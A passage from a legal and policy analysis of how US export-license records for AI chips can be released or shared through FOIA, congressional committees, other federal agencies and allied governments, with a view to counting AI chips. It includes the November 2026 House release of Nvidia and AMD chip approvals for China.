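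Suppose a BIS analyst uses the license files to compile a spreadsheet of AI chips approved for export to Malaysia. One row shows the 10,000 chips that Larch, an invented company, may sell to Straits Compute, and the last row gives the total for Malaysia. A journalist then requests the spreadsheet.

Larch's row is clearly confidential, because copying protected facts into a new file does not make them public. The total is a harder case because nobody submitted it. BIS would presumably argue that it derived the total from protected information, but in October Bates rejected a claim that relied partly on that phrase. In April, however, the court let BIS withhold memoranda that officials had written themselves, so a document is not public just because the government wrote it. But a memorandum can repeat what a company or an informant told the government, which a total drawn from many companies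 does not do.

A farm law on the Department of Justice list protects what farmers report but explicitly exempts statistics that do not identify who supplied the information. Section 1761(h) has no such exception, so BIS could argue that Congress meant to protect totals too. Given Commerce's past releases, the journalist probably has the better argument, unless Larch accounts for nearly all of the total.

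If the court's view on separating documents holds, BIS might withhold the whole spreadsheet because of Larch's row, even if the last row would be harmless by itself. The journalist would do better to ask for any existing document that contains only totals. FOIA does not require BIS to add up the chips if it hasn't already done so.

Whether BIS could withhold an analysis based on other material would depend more on the October test. If BIS used an investigation to estimate the number of smuggled chips, the estimate would be close to a listed activity. If it used news reports to make the estimate for a general policy paper, it would have to explain which licensing or enforcement activity the paper resembled. It could also claim another exemption, such as the one for internal deliberations.

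Exemption 4, which covers confidential business information, could also protect some totals. In March 2026 a court considered the Washington Post's request for crash reports on cars with driver assistance systems. According to FOIA Advisor, Tesla drivers could see individual data points for their own cars, but the court still let the government withhold some of the same information in the aggregate form Tesla had submitted. Similarly, each chip buyer knows its own order but not what the seller has shipped to everyone else.

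### Who could sue to stop a release

In all of these cases, the requester wanted more disclosure. A company can also bring a "reverse" FOIA suit, which the Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) describes as an attempt by the business that submitted information to stop the agency from giving it to a requester.

The leading case is the Supreme Court's 1979 decision in *Chrysler v. Brown*. Chrysler, a federal contractor, sued to stop the government from releasing some of the reports it had to file on its hiring of women and minorities. The Court held that FOIA's exemptions allow an agency to withhold records but do not require it to, so a company cannot use them to block a release. Chrysler also could not sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, which is a criminal law. But it could ask a court to review the agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a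 release that violated the Trade Secrets Act would be unlawful. The Court added that an agency's regulation can authorize disclosure only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue it.

Exporters mostly can't get the kind of judicial review allowed in *Chrysler*, because 50 U.S.C. 4821(a) rules it out for functions under ECRA, except in some penalty cases. Larch therefore has no ordinary way to sue BIS for releasing its license, although a journalist can still sue BIS under FOIA for withholding it. BIS still expects some disputes to reach court, and its *Information Sharing for Purposes of Judicial Review* (2020) covers the information it shares in them.

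A company can still claim that BIS acted entirely outside its powers, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Xinjiang textile company that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labor argued that ECRA did not permit listings for human rights reasons. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it. Because ordinary judicial review was unavailable, the company had to show that BIS had broken a "clear and mandatory" limit, and a plausible argument that the agency had misread the statute was not enough.

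Larch's chances under this standard would depend on what BIS did with the file. If BIS published the license without a national-interest determination by the Secretary, Larch would have a strong claim, because Congress plainly told BIS to withhold such information from the public. If the Secretary had made the determination, the claim would almost certainly fail. If BIS gave the file to Japan in confidence, Larch would have to argue that this was a "public disclosure", which would make it hard to show that BIS had crossed a clear limit. The Trade Secrets Act would give Larch a better argument, because it also covers private disclosures, but the government could reply that some other law authorized the transfer.

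Exporters file shipment data, by contrast, under the census title, so 4821(a) does not obviously apply, and a company might be able to challenge the data's release as Chrysler did. A census that relied on export filings could therefore face more litigation than one that relied on license files.

Larch might also seek compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising secrecy by statute. Monsanto could not use this claim to stop the disclosure, however, as long as it could sue for compensation afterwards. Larch's case would be weaker than Monsanto's, because section 1761(h) puts every applicant on notice that the Secretary may release the data.

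### Confidential transfers to other governments

No court appears to have ruled on whether BIS may give a license record to a foreign government in confidence. The four decisions that the Department of Justice cites for section 1761(h) all arose from requests from the public, so the judges were deciding whether Commerce could refuse to disclose information and had no reason to consider whether it could choose to. A lawsuit over a transfer is also unlikely, since the exporter might never find out about it.

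Courts have also considered whether sharing a record abroad makes it available to everyone under FOIA. In *Students Against Genocide v. Department of State* (2001), a group sought reconnaissance photographs from Bosnia that American officials had shown to delegates at the UN Security Council. The D.C. Circuit held that this had not put the photographs in the public domain, so the government could still withhold them. However, the United States had kept the photographs, while a census would probably require it to hand over data that the recipient could store and copy.

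The agreement itself could protect data that Japan sends to the United States. The Department of Justice list includes agreements with South Korea, Switzerland, Denmark and Australia on mutual help in criminal cases. American courts have let the government withhold evidence it received under these agreements because each contains a confidentiality clause. A similar clause in a census treaty would give Japan a second reason, besides section 1761(h), to expect that its chip figures would not be released under FOIA. Japanese disclosure law would still apply to Larch's figures in Tokyo.

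## How Congress obtains license data and makes it public

Members of Congress can get license files much more easily than journalists can, because they don't need FOIA and BIS can't refuse them by citing Exemption 3. Section 1761(h)(2) lets two members of each relevant committee demand the information BIS holds, and the committee can then publish it without the Commerce Secretary's approval. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has released license data at least three times since 2021, most recently on November 19, 2026, when it named Chinese companies that BIS had cleared to buy AI chips.

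### The right to demand records

Under paragraph (2), section 1761 does not authorize officials to withhold information from Congress or GAO. If the chairman or ranking minority member of a committee or subcommittee with jurisdiction asks, BIS must provide any information it obtained under ECRA, the EAR or the 1979 act, including license applications. The ranking minority member leads the committee members from the party that does not control the committee. House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking clearly have jurisdiction, because they handle export control legislation.

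Congress has similar rights to information held by other agencies. According to Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos.' Nonpublic Info from Regulators* (2022), an agency may not use FOIA's exemption for trade secrets to withhold them from Congress. The National Transportation Safety Board generally can't disclose trade secrets, but that restriction does not apply to congressional committees with jurisdiction over the subject.

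ECRA is more unusual in giving this right to the minority. In 2017 the Department of Justice concluded that individual members of Congress, including ranking minority members, have no authority to conduct oversight unless their chamber or a committee delegates it to them. An administration that accepts this view can consider itself free to ignore most letters from the opposing party, but a letter that invokes section 1761(h)(2) creates a legal duty.

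The duty covers information that BIS "obtained", the same word that makes totals hard to classify under paragraph (1). This clearly includes license applications but arguably not an internal memo about whether to change a rule, because BIS wrote it. Even so, BIS couldn't cite section 1761 to withhold the memo.

Congress set no deadline for BIS to answer and no penalty for failing to. A chairman can follow up with a subpoena, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Affairs, 119th Congress* (2025) makes this one of the few actions that require more than a third of the members for a quorum. A ranking minority member can't issue a subpoena alone, and courts haven't settled whether they could sue. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let House Democrats sue under a different law, which entitles any seven members of the House oversight committee to request records.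 The Supreme Court vacated that decision in 2023 after the members dropped their case.

GAO has narrower access. It must request the information from the agency that originally obtained it, and that agency can withhold material to protect intelligence and law enforcement sources, methods and activities. GAO's general access law also applies, and it allows the head of GAO to sue an agency that refuses. The President or the budget director can block the suit by certifying that the record falls into certain categories, such as internal deliberations, and that disclosure would substantially impair the government's work.

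If confidential information identifies an individual, GAO staff may share it only with Congress. If "individual" has its usual legal meaning of a human being, this restriction does not protect a company's name, but the Trade Secrets Act probably does. GAO could still help with a census by auditing BIS's totals against the files behind them and publishing its findings about errors without publishing the files.

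### When a committee may publish

A committee, subcommittee or member may disclose information "submitted on a confidential basis" only if the full committee determines that withholding it is contrary to the national interest. The Secretary applies a similar test under paragraph (1), but the two decisions are independent, so a committee can publish what the Secretary wants to keep secret. The law firm article *New legislation expected to increase congressional oversight of US export controls*, on Mondaq, points out that either decision can make specific transactions public, and suggests that companies consider the possible publicity when making export control decisions.

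Congress probably specified the "full" committee to stop subcommittees, which can also request records, from releasing them on their own. The committee does not have to hold a hearing or warn the companies. A third of the members is a quorum for most actions of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, so the votes of just over a sixth of the members may be enough to approve a release, unless another House rule or law requires a majority to be present. Members can't vote by proxy.

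It is less clear who must have submitted the information in confidence. If Congress meant the exporter, a national total that BIS calculated may fall outside the restriction, in which case any member could publish it. If Congress meant BIS, BIS could bring the total under the restriction by marking it confidential before sending it to the committee.

### The releases of 2021 and 2023

In October 2021 the House Foreign Affairs Committee, then controlled by Democrats, voted to release license data that Republicans had pressed for. The data covered two Chinese companies on the Entity List, the telecommunications company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. Reuters reported that over the roughly six months ending in April 2021, BIS had approved 113 licenses worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers and 188 worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's.

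BIS objected that arbitrary snapshots of licensing data could politicize the process and misrepresent the national security judgments behind it. It also pointed out that an approved license does not mean the goods were shipped. The second point has some merit. The Huawei licenses averaged about $540 million each, and a license normally lasts four years, so exporters had good reason to ask for more than they expected to sell. But the Secretary could have supplied the missing context by releasing more of the data.

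In early 2023, when Republicans controlled the House, the committee released another total, which showed that BIS had approved more than $23 billion worth of licenses for sales to listed Chinese companies in the first quarter of 2022. Neither release would have helped much in counting AI chips, because the dollar values covered many kinds of goods.

### Unanswered requests

BIS does not always answer quickly. In January 2023 the House committee listed earlier requests that BIS had not answered, even though the law gave BIS no general right to refuse.

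On July 23, 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used the minority's right to demand documents and information from Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads BIS, about a possible loophole for chips made in foreign factories (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026). Huawei had used a front company to order what may have been millions of advanced chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring such manufacturers to presume that advanced chips need an export license unless they carry out certain checks on the customer.

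Warren argued that this rule depended on the worldwide license requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was not enforcing. A manufacturer could therefore again make chips for an unknown intermediary in a third country without asking BIS. She wrote that Kessler had failed to confirm that BIS was enforcing the requirement.

It is unclear whether Kessler gave Warren the documents. BIS has since removed the AI Diffusion Rule, which at least settles the status of that requirement. But if Warren is right about the loophole, even a complete answer would omit the chips exported through it, because those exports leave no license record and her right to demand information does not oblige BIS to collect it.

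The chairman also has to ask separately for each set of files. On November 17, 2026, Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who now chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Kessler demanding information on chip smuggling and export licenses connected with the company Megaspeed and its affiliate Speedmatrix. Two days later he published data on China that his committee already had.

### The annual report on listed companies

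Congress made some of this reporting automatic in Public Law 119-34, the *Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act* (2025). Mast supported the bill in the House debate of May 5, 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025), and it became law on August 19. As Akin points out, the committees could already request everything in the new reports, but now the Commerce Department has to send it every year if Congress has appropriated the money.

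The Commerce Department sends the reports to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. For each license application, it must list the applicant, a brief description of the item, the end user's name and location, an estimated value, the decision and the date of submission. It must also include the date, place and result of end-use checks, and aggregate statistics on the applications. Only the aggregate statistics are public. The department must leave out anything that could jeopardize an ongoing investigation, so a suspected smuggler may be missing from the report while the investigation is under way.

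These reports have four other gaps that matter for a count of AI chips:

- They cover only recipients located in an arms-embargoed country such as China. A Chinese company's data center in Malaysia falls outside them, even if BIS has put the local subsidiary on the Entity List.
- The recipient must also be on the Entity List or on BIS's Military End-User List. The second list is not exhaustive, as the law firm Baker McKenzie points out in *US president set to sign export control transparency act into law*, so an exporter may need a license because of a buyer's military ties even though the buyer is on neither list.
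- The Commerce Department has to report the value of the goods but not the number of units.
- It has to name the applicant and the end user but not the intermediaries, which are often the companies that investigators suspect of smuggling.

The second gap is especially large. The Pentagon keeps its own list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba and Tencent, but being on that list alone does not bring a company's licenses into the report. A license to sell H200s to Alibaba would be missing unless BIS had also put Alibaba on one of its two lists.

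The first report was due by August 19, 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commerce Department delivered it, because there is little public evidence when a confidential report goes to two committees. The tables in Mast's November release date from May, so they don't show whether the report was delivered. Even if it was, the committees could publish its company-level details only under the same conditions as other confidential license data, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains.

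### The release of November 19, 2026

The third release was much more detailed. On the afternoon of November 19, Mast published BIS records on applications to sell Nvidia and AMD chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) describes this as the most detailed public disclosure in ECRA's history.

Companies applied to sell 3,444,160 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 across 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026). The licenses covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists the largest named buyers. The Washington Post, as quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026), reported that almost 580,000 of the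 approved chips were Nvidia's, which leaves about 300,000 for AMD.

| Buyer or its parent company | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000, through Oriental Power Holdings |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000, through Beijing Zitiao |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | |
| DiDi | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | |
| BYD | 4,000 | |
| Other buyers (the remainder) | About 308,000 | |
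| Total | Almost 580,000 | About 300,000 |

BIS probably limited each seller to supplying 75,000 chips to each buyer, since that figure appears so often. Tencent and ByteDance could each have bought 150,000 chips by using both sellers. Readers can see this only if they know that Oriental Power Holdings belongs to Tencent and Beijing Zitiao belongs to ByteDance. A census by holder would need the same ownership information.

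BIS approved about a quarter of the chips companies requested. It did not necessarily refuse the other 2.56 million, because some applications may still have been pending and others may have been approved for smaller quantities. The total requested may also count resubmitted applications twice. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, about six times the number BIS approved for that buyer.

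The approved total is also a poor count of the chips in China. BIS marked the licenses "Approved, not shipped" in tables dated May 11, 2026. In July, Kessler told the committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few", according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s.

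Nvidia's revenue allows another rough check on how many of the approved chips were sold. The company reported $2.4 billion in quarterly revenue from sales of H200s and related chips in China, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips, or 14% of the number BIS approved for Nvidia. The true share could be higher or lower, since the price is a guess and the revenue covers only one quarter. Still, using the approved total in a chip census would probably overstate China's holdings from these sales several times over. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

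Chris McGuire, a former US official, evidently confused approvals with shipments when he told Reuters it was astonishing that over 30% of the AI chips "sent to China" had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list. The four listed buyers, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%, which matches his figure. The number of chips each company received is unknown. More broadly, McGuire said Commerce may not have seriously reviewed the licenses for national security risks. But Bloomberg Law reported that the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

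Mast was also concerned about companies other than the final buyers. Nvidia's applications listed Maginfra and New Matrix, which he called fake companies and suspected smuggling fronts. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and ties to companies under national security sanctions. Mast said it would be a tremendous concern "if" BIS had approved sales to them, so the release seems to leave open whether it did. The committee also raised questions about Aivres Systems. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application, but those ratings are only the sellers' claims.

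Most of the other reactions concerned the licensing policy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said BIS seemed to have approved the licenses with little scrutiny. BIS replied that several agencies take part in licensing decisions and that it had given Congress information on denials as well as approvals. Nvidia said the review had lasted more than half a year and led to strict conditions and limited volumes. AMD said it complied with export control law. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, thought approving about one chip in four suggested a real process, and called H200 sales to China a rounding error compared with the market's size.

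The release may have hurt the two sellers, though it is hard to tell how much. Nvidia's shares closed down 3.3% that day and AMD's 7.7%, but the Nasdaq index fell 2.2% too. Share prices are also a poor measure of the competitive harm that exporters usually fear from disclosure. Nvidia and AMD can now each see how many chips the other had permission to sell to several of the same customers.

### Whether the committee voted

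By law, the full committee decides whether to publish, but the committee's announcement said that Mast "exercised his authorities" under ECRA. Neither the announcement nor the Reuters report mentions a vote. Inquisitr reported that members voted that day to make the documents public, but gave no source.

A recorded vote in an open meeting should be easy to confirm, because the committee's rules require it to publish the result and each member's vote within 48 hours. A voice vote would not record how each member voted. The committee can meet in private if an open meeting would endanger national security, or for certain other reasons, but only after voting in open session to do so. Business meetings normally need a week's public notice, although the chairman can shorten this for good cause after consulting the ranking minority member.

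Mast may instead have relied on an earlier vote, or on a rule or resolution that let him decide for the committee, but the announcement cites neither. Meeks would have had an obvious reason to complain if Mast had bypassed the committee, yet in his reported remarks he criticized the approvals and not their publication. This is weak evidence that the members had agreed to the release. Public information does not settle whether they made the required determination, and Mast's use of the word "authorities" does not establish that he broke the law.

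### What a member could face

A member of Congress who published confidential license data without the committee's determination would violate section 1761(h)(2), but would probably never be taken to court for it. The provision has no penalty of its own, and the Trade Secrets Act, which applies to officers and employees of the United States and its agencies, probably does not cover members of Congress.

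A prosecutor would also have to overcome the Speech or Debate Clause of the Constitution, which says members may not be questioned "in any other Place" about what they say in Congress. The Supreme Court reads the clause as immunity from prosecution and civil suits for legislative acts, including votes and committee work. At a subcommittee meeting in 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and put them in the record. The Court held in *Gravel v. United States* (1972) that he and his aide were immune for what they did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private publisher to print the papers.

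The clause gives less protection to press releases. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Court let a scientist sue a senator for libel over a press release and newsletters that mocked his federally funded research. It reasoned that telling the public about Congress's work is not a legislative act. Mast released the license records through a press release that linked to copies on Scribd, a document-sharing website. The clause would almost certainly protect a vote to publish the records or a decision to put them in a hearing record, but a court might treat Mast's release differently.

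A company would also need a law that gave it the right to sue over an unauthorized release, and section 1761(h)(2) does not obviously do so. Even a successful suit would come too late to keep the information secret. A lawyer who discussed possible leaks of the new annual reports with Export Compliance Daily said there would be "some opportunity to pursue litigation", but that the company's reputation would already be damaged.

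The remaining check is discipline by Congress itself. The House can reprimand, censure or fine a member by majority vote, or expel one by a two-thirds vote. But it would be unlikely to punish a committee chairman from the majority party for a release that most of that party supported. Staff are more exposed, because a member can dismiss them and the Speech or Debate Clause protects an aide only for acts that would be legislative if the member did them.

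### Foreign data in the committees' hands

The committees' rights would extend to data that other governments gave BIS for a compute census. If Japan sent BIS its chip figures under an agreement, and BIS received them under ECRA, the chairman or ranking minority member of either committee could ask for them. The committee could then publish the figures even if the Commerce Secretary and the Japanese government objected. The Secretary could promise Japan not to publish them, but that promise wouldn't bind Congress. Congress could make that commitment itself by including an exception in the law that put the agreement into effect.

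The committee has used all three releases so far to question BIS's decisions about Chinese buyers, and it would have less reason to publish the inventory of an ally such as Japan. The risk of publication does not depend on which party is in charge, since Democrats controlled the committee for the first release and Republicans for the other two. The risk would probably be greatest if the figures suggested that chips were reaching China through Japan.

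A committee that supported a census could also use the same power to release American license data for it. After Mast published the November tables, any government could read how many chips BIS had approved for Tencent or ByteDance, without needing an agreement or a determination by the Secretary.

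## How the data move between US agencies

Federal agencies can get license files from BIS without a FOIA request or the help of a committee chairman. Section 1761(h)(3) requires officials to share some export control information with the agencies that enforce the controls, and it lets BIS share license files with any other agency. A federal office that wanted to count AI chips could therefore probably get the files legally. Turning them into a reliable count would be harder, because BIS keeps its records in several poorly connected systems and auditors have found many gaps in those records.

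### Three rules for sharing

Subparagraph (A) of the provision, in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, requires officials with export control roles to tell the agencies responsible for enforcing ECRA anything they learn that is relevant to enforcement. The U.S. Code's *§ 4814. Administration of export controls* lists these officials: the Secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence, and the heads of other agencies "as appropriate". If the Energy Department learned that a data center in Malaysia had illegally resold its chips, it would have to tell BIS. But it couldn't use this rule to get files from BIS, because the rule requires sharing only with enforcement agencies.

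Subparagraph (C) requires the President to ensure that the enforcement agencies consult regularly and give one another the licensing and enforcement information they need for enforcement. ECRA does not list these agencies, but the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System* (2013) names Commerce, units of the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Justice as responsible for criminal enforcement.

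Subparagraph (D) allows agencies without enforcement authority to receive licensing or enforcement information "on a case-by-case basis". Congress set no test for these requests, so BIS has wide discretion to refuse them.

The duties in (A) and (C) have limits that protect sources and methods. For example, an agency can warn BIS about a buyer without revealing its informant. None of the three rules applies to companies' answers to Census Bureau surveys, and agencies may share tax return information only as the tax code allows. Congress did not exclude shipment filings, which are more useful for counting chips than survey answers or tax returns.

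### Joint review of applications

State, Defense and Energy can see a chip license application before BIS decides on it. *Executive Order 12981* (Clinton, 1995) gave the authority to review any application to these three departments and to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which State absorbed in 1999. In ECRA, Congress said that licensing should be consistent with the order's procedures.

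As issued in 1995, the order gives Commerce nine days to check an application and refer it. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that doesn't respond is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an Operating Committee, appointed by the Commerce Secretary, decides. A department that objects can appeal to a committee of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board and finally to the President. The assistant secretaries and the board decide by majority vote, so the other three departments together can outvote Commerce. The CIA takes part without a vote.

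These rights have not prevented disputes over AI chips. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson (2026) report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* that Commerce let Chinese companies handle Nvidia chips even though cabinet officials and intelligence agencies saw a risk to national security. It is unclear whether any department used the appeals process.

The order also tells all agencies to respond promptly, case by case, when another agency asks for information about past license applications. This is the closest a counting office outside BIS would come to having a right to the data. However, the order says that it creates no rights enforceable in court, and an agency could respond by refusing the request.

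### Where the files are

GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) describes four systems that agencies use to share export license data. BIS processes applications in an unclassified system called CUESS, which other agencies can access only at certain times, such as when their own system is down. BIS sends them the applications through USXPORTS, a classified Defense Department system. It stores other documents, including reports on whether foreign buyers are trustworthy, on a classified website. When agencies disagree about an application, BIS sends them further information by classified email.

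Only a limited number of people at Defense and Energy can use the classified website. Energy officials told GAO they don't always know a report on a buyer exists, so they may not think to look for it. Some reviewers have recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, because BIS then has to share more information. A count of denial recommendations would therefore overstate how often other agencies actually opposed a sale.

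The copies that agencies hold can also differ from the final license. Defense officials identified seven licenses from which they said BIS had removed conditions after the Operating Committee agreed to them. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five. It said that in three cases the conditions repeated promises the exporter had already made, and in the other two they concerned items or uses outside the transaction. Defense officials found the changes only when they looked up old licenses as precedents for new applications. Seven licenses are too few to show how common the problem is, but they are a good reason to take license conditions from BIS's own files.

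GAO recommended that Commerce give reviewers access to all relevant information and consult them before changing conditions. Commerce agreed but said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further, and GAO still lists the recommendations as open. GAO had already called for better coordination among export control programs in a 2017 report cited by the Congressional Research Service (2018).

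### Coordinating enforcement

Enforcement agencies also work together outside the licensing process. In 2010 President Obama created the Export Enforcement Coordination Center in the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies share leads and avoid interfering with one another's investigations. In 2023 Commerce and Justice launched the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, which investigates attempts by hostile states to obtain sensitive technology. Both bodies focus on investigations, so they would be more useful for finding smuggled chips than for counting legally exported ones.

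This cooperation depends on BIS recording its officers' findings, which it has often done late or not at all. BIS is supposed to put companies on an internal watch list after an end-use check goes badly, so that officials examine their later license applications more closely. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia* (2026) looked at 94 checks that officers could not complete in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. In 15 cases BIS never added the company to the list. In another 23 it took more than a year, and the longest delay was 706 days. During that time, officials could have reviewed a new application from the same company without knowing that the check had not been completed.

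The audit of checks in China and Hong Kong found similar delays. Besides the 23 visits never made, 76 checks were still open in BIS's case-management system, half of them for more than a year. For most of these checks, officers had made the visit, but specialists had not rated the results and sent them to a supervisor. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. A supervisor partly blamed the software, which cannot alert staff to overdue checks. BIS intends to overhaul its computer systems but has no plans to add alerts.

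### What the checks can say about other chips

End-use checks are a poor sample for estimating how many chips are missing, because specialists deliberately choose risky shipments to check. BIS told the auditors that almost 20% of the checks related to Russia and Belarus had ended without a favorable rating, and presented this as evidence that it was choosing well. The rate among ordinary buyers is presumably lower. If officers could not find 5% of the chips they looked for, an office that reduced its count of all chips by 5% would therefore probably subtract too many.

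Statisticians can often correct for a biased sample if they know how it was chosen, but they would struggle to do so here. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks related to Russia and Belarus and found that they used different methods. One searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. Most did not know about or use BIS's main guide to choosing targets, and the specialists kept no records of the analysis behind their choices. The inspector general had also reported inconsistent methods in 2020. BIS then wrote guides, but they covered only how to enter data.

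The audit found that 71% of the files it reviewed lacked supporting records, but the share for all checks could be quite different. Its sample of 157 checks included all 132 with an unfavorable or unverified rating but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, which the auditors picked by judgment.

BIS said its resources limited the number of checks. During the audit period it had 11 export control officers and one analyst abroad, plus two agents who traveled from the United States. It accepted four of the auditors' six recommendations on Russia and Belarus and both of those on China. It refused to set an appropriate number of checks on high-risk shipments, arguing that a target would encourage officers to rush. That is a reasonable concern, but a census would benefit more from a small random sample than from many extra checks on suspicious buyers.

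### A request for every chip license

If the government set up an office in 2027 to count AI chips, and that office asked BIS for every chip license since 2022, its legal position would depend on which part of the government it belonged to.

| Rule in section 1761(h)(3) | Office inside BIS | Office in the Energy Department |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Officials must report information relevant to enforcement | Other agencies must send BIS what they learn about violations | The department must send such information to BIS but gets no files in return |
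| (C) Enforcement agencies must exchange information | BIS can ask the other enforcement agencies for what it needs | Does not apply |
| (D) Other agencies may receive information case by case | Not needed | BIS may hand over the licenses but can refuse |

An office inside BIS would have the easiest task, because its staff would use files that BIS already holds. The Commerce Secretary could also put the office elsewhere in the department, such as in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. BIS might then have to treat the office's request for files as a separate case, because subparagraph (D) refers to "offices" as well as agencies, but the Secretary oversees both BIS and the office and could approve the request.

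The Energy Department would have to persuade BIS. It could cite the executive order's instruction on historical information, and if BIS still refused, the Energy Department could ask the White House to intervene. BIS might object that a request for every chip license is not "case by case", but the phrase probably means that BIS must consider each request on its merits, and one request can cover many files. An automatic feed of every new license would be harder to justify, so an office that updated its count every quarter might need a new approval each time.

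Energy could also start with the applications it has received as a reviewer. Section 1761(h)(3) does not clearly bar a department from using those files for a second purpose, although BIS might object. The files could be incomplete, since the order lets departments decline to review certain types of application.

An office in the Department of Homeland Security would have a stronger claim to license data than one in the Department of Energy, because subparagraph (C) requires BIS to exchange information with other enforcement agencies. The requirement covers only information that is "necessary" for enforcement. Files on buyers suspected of smuggling would clearly qualify, but records of every license since 2022 might not, unless the office could explain how a full count would help it find missing chips.

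None of these offices would need a new law to get the licenses, or a national-interest determination to use them inside the government. The legal problem is therefore small for an office inside Commerce and moderate for one outside it, which would depend on BIS's cooperation or an order from the President. The recipients would still have to keep the files from the public, and the Trade Secrets Act would apply to their employees.

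### From licenses to a count

The first practical problem is that the facts about one sale are in different systems. In the earlier example, CUESS would contain Larch's license for 10,000 chips, the Automated Export System would contain the shipment of 8,000 to Straits Compute in Malaysia, and the case-management system for end-use checks would contain the 7,900 an officer later found. The case-management system can't merge data from several sources or import selected shipments from the export systems, so specialists enter information by hand. Some new specialists lack the clearance to search certain export systems and work from spreadsheets that colleagues give them.

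For chip licenses alone, a few analysts could probably do the work by hand, reading every large license and matching it to shipments. The records that Mast published in November covered almost 880,000 approved chips in only 21 applications. They also show that BIS can list chip approvals by buyer and quantity when Congress asks. But BIS has few people to spare. According to GAO, the number of license applications BIS processed rose by 53% between 2013 and 2023, to 37,943, while funded positions in the part of BIS that handles licensing went from 217 in 2013 to 218 in 2024.

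The office would also have to decide what counts as an AI chip. BIS introduced classification 3A090 in October 2022 and widened it a year later to cover chips such as Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the original limits. A search for 3A090 would miss some H800s that Nvidia legally exported before the change. The office would do better to search for model numbers, and would have to look for those H800s in the shipment data.

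Many more chips would be missing from the license data because their exporters did not need a license. Malaysia is the clearest case. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS extended the license requirement to Malaysia only in November 2026. Most chips that reached Malaysia before then left no license record, so a table of licenses by year would show a jump even if the number of chips shipped there had hardly changed.

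Shipment filings would cover many of these chips, but not what happened to them later. Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, said in Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) that BIS could use more information about controlled exports leaving third countries. If a company moves chips from Malaysia to Indonesia without telling BIS, the best record may be in Malaysian customs data, so US agencies can't solve this by sharing more of their own files.

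Finally, the office would have to protect the combined data, which would be more valuable to a spy than any single license. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025) describes a test in which the inspector general's staff simulated attacks on BIS's network. BIS did not notice the attacks until the testers deliberately set off alerts, and it then failed to remove the testers from its network, MeriTalk reported. Unless BIS has since fixed these weaknesses, its network would be a risky place to keep a list of the world's largest AI data centers.

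## What the United States can tell allied governments

BIS can give license files to any federal agency, but Congress did not say whether it can give them to allied governments such as Japan's. Section 1761(h) has rules only for sharing them with Congress, GAO and other parts of the US government. The United States already exchanges a good deal of export control information with other countries, but it tells them more about the sales it refuses than about those it approves. The main formal exchange leaves out most information on AI chips.

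### Reasons to think BIS may share

The simplest argument for sharing is that BIS only has to keep the listed information from "public disclosure". If Japanese officials receive a file and promise to keep it secret, nobody has made it public in the ordinary sense. Similarly, in section 748.1(c) of the EAR, BIS promises applicants only that it will not make their information available "to the public" without approval. The protected list also includes information "furnished" under international agreements, so Congress may have expected some data to go abroad.

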